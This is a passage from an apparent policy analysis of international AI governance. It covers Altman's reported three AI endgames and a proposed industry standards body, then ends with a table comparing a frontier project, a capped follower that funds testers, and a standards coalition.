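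The companies have shown some interest in inspection. At the October meeting, Altman described three possible paths, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*: an international body like the IAEA, a merger of the main laboratories, or a single company powerful enough to shut out its rivals. He reportedly preferred the first and called the last "terrible" (The News International, *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*). Stating that preference commits him to little while no such body exists.

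OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. They hope to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027. Meta and Nvidia object that it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026). The founders have not agreed whether the body should test models itself or leave this to others, so a bloc with good testers could offer to do it. Its testers would have no commercial interest in the results as long as the bloc did not sell a competing model.

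### Three designs compared

Some of these choices tend to go together. A frontier project would probably keep its weights secret, admit armed forces and let governments decide when to halt. A capped follower with a testing mission would stay at least a year behind the frontier, serve civilian users and fund an independent group of testers. A standards coalition would face few of these choices. The ratings below are judgements that assume each design works roughly as its founders intend.

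| | Frontier project | Capped follower with a testing mission | Standards coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added competition | High: if it catches up, the leaders have another close rival. | Low: a year's lag keeps it out of the contest for first place. | None: it trains no models. |
| Likely US reaction | Hostile: it threatens American sales and raises security fears. | Wary: it takes few customers but could later try to catch up. | Mild at first: threats would follow if its rules cost American companies money. |
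| Likely Chinese reaction | Mixed: it weakens American control but may strengthen America's allies. | Mild: it stays behind China's own models. | Mild: China supports international rules but would resist foreign inspectors. |
| Leverage | Medium: a strong model earns a hearing, but only after years of spending. | Low to medium: good testers are useful, but the leaders can do without its model. | Low: its strongest tools, market bans and chip controls, are costly to use. |
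| Cohesion | Medium: members share something valuable but will argue over money and control. | Medium: a reserve model rewards membership, but a crisis would strain the ceiling. | High while membership is cheap: members may leave once it requires sacrifice. |
| Neutrality | Low: it would be inspecting its own competitors. | Medium: its testers are independent, but the same governments own a model. | Medium to high: it has no model to favour, but many members are American allies. |
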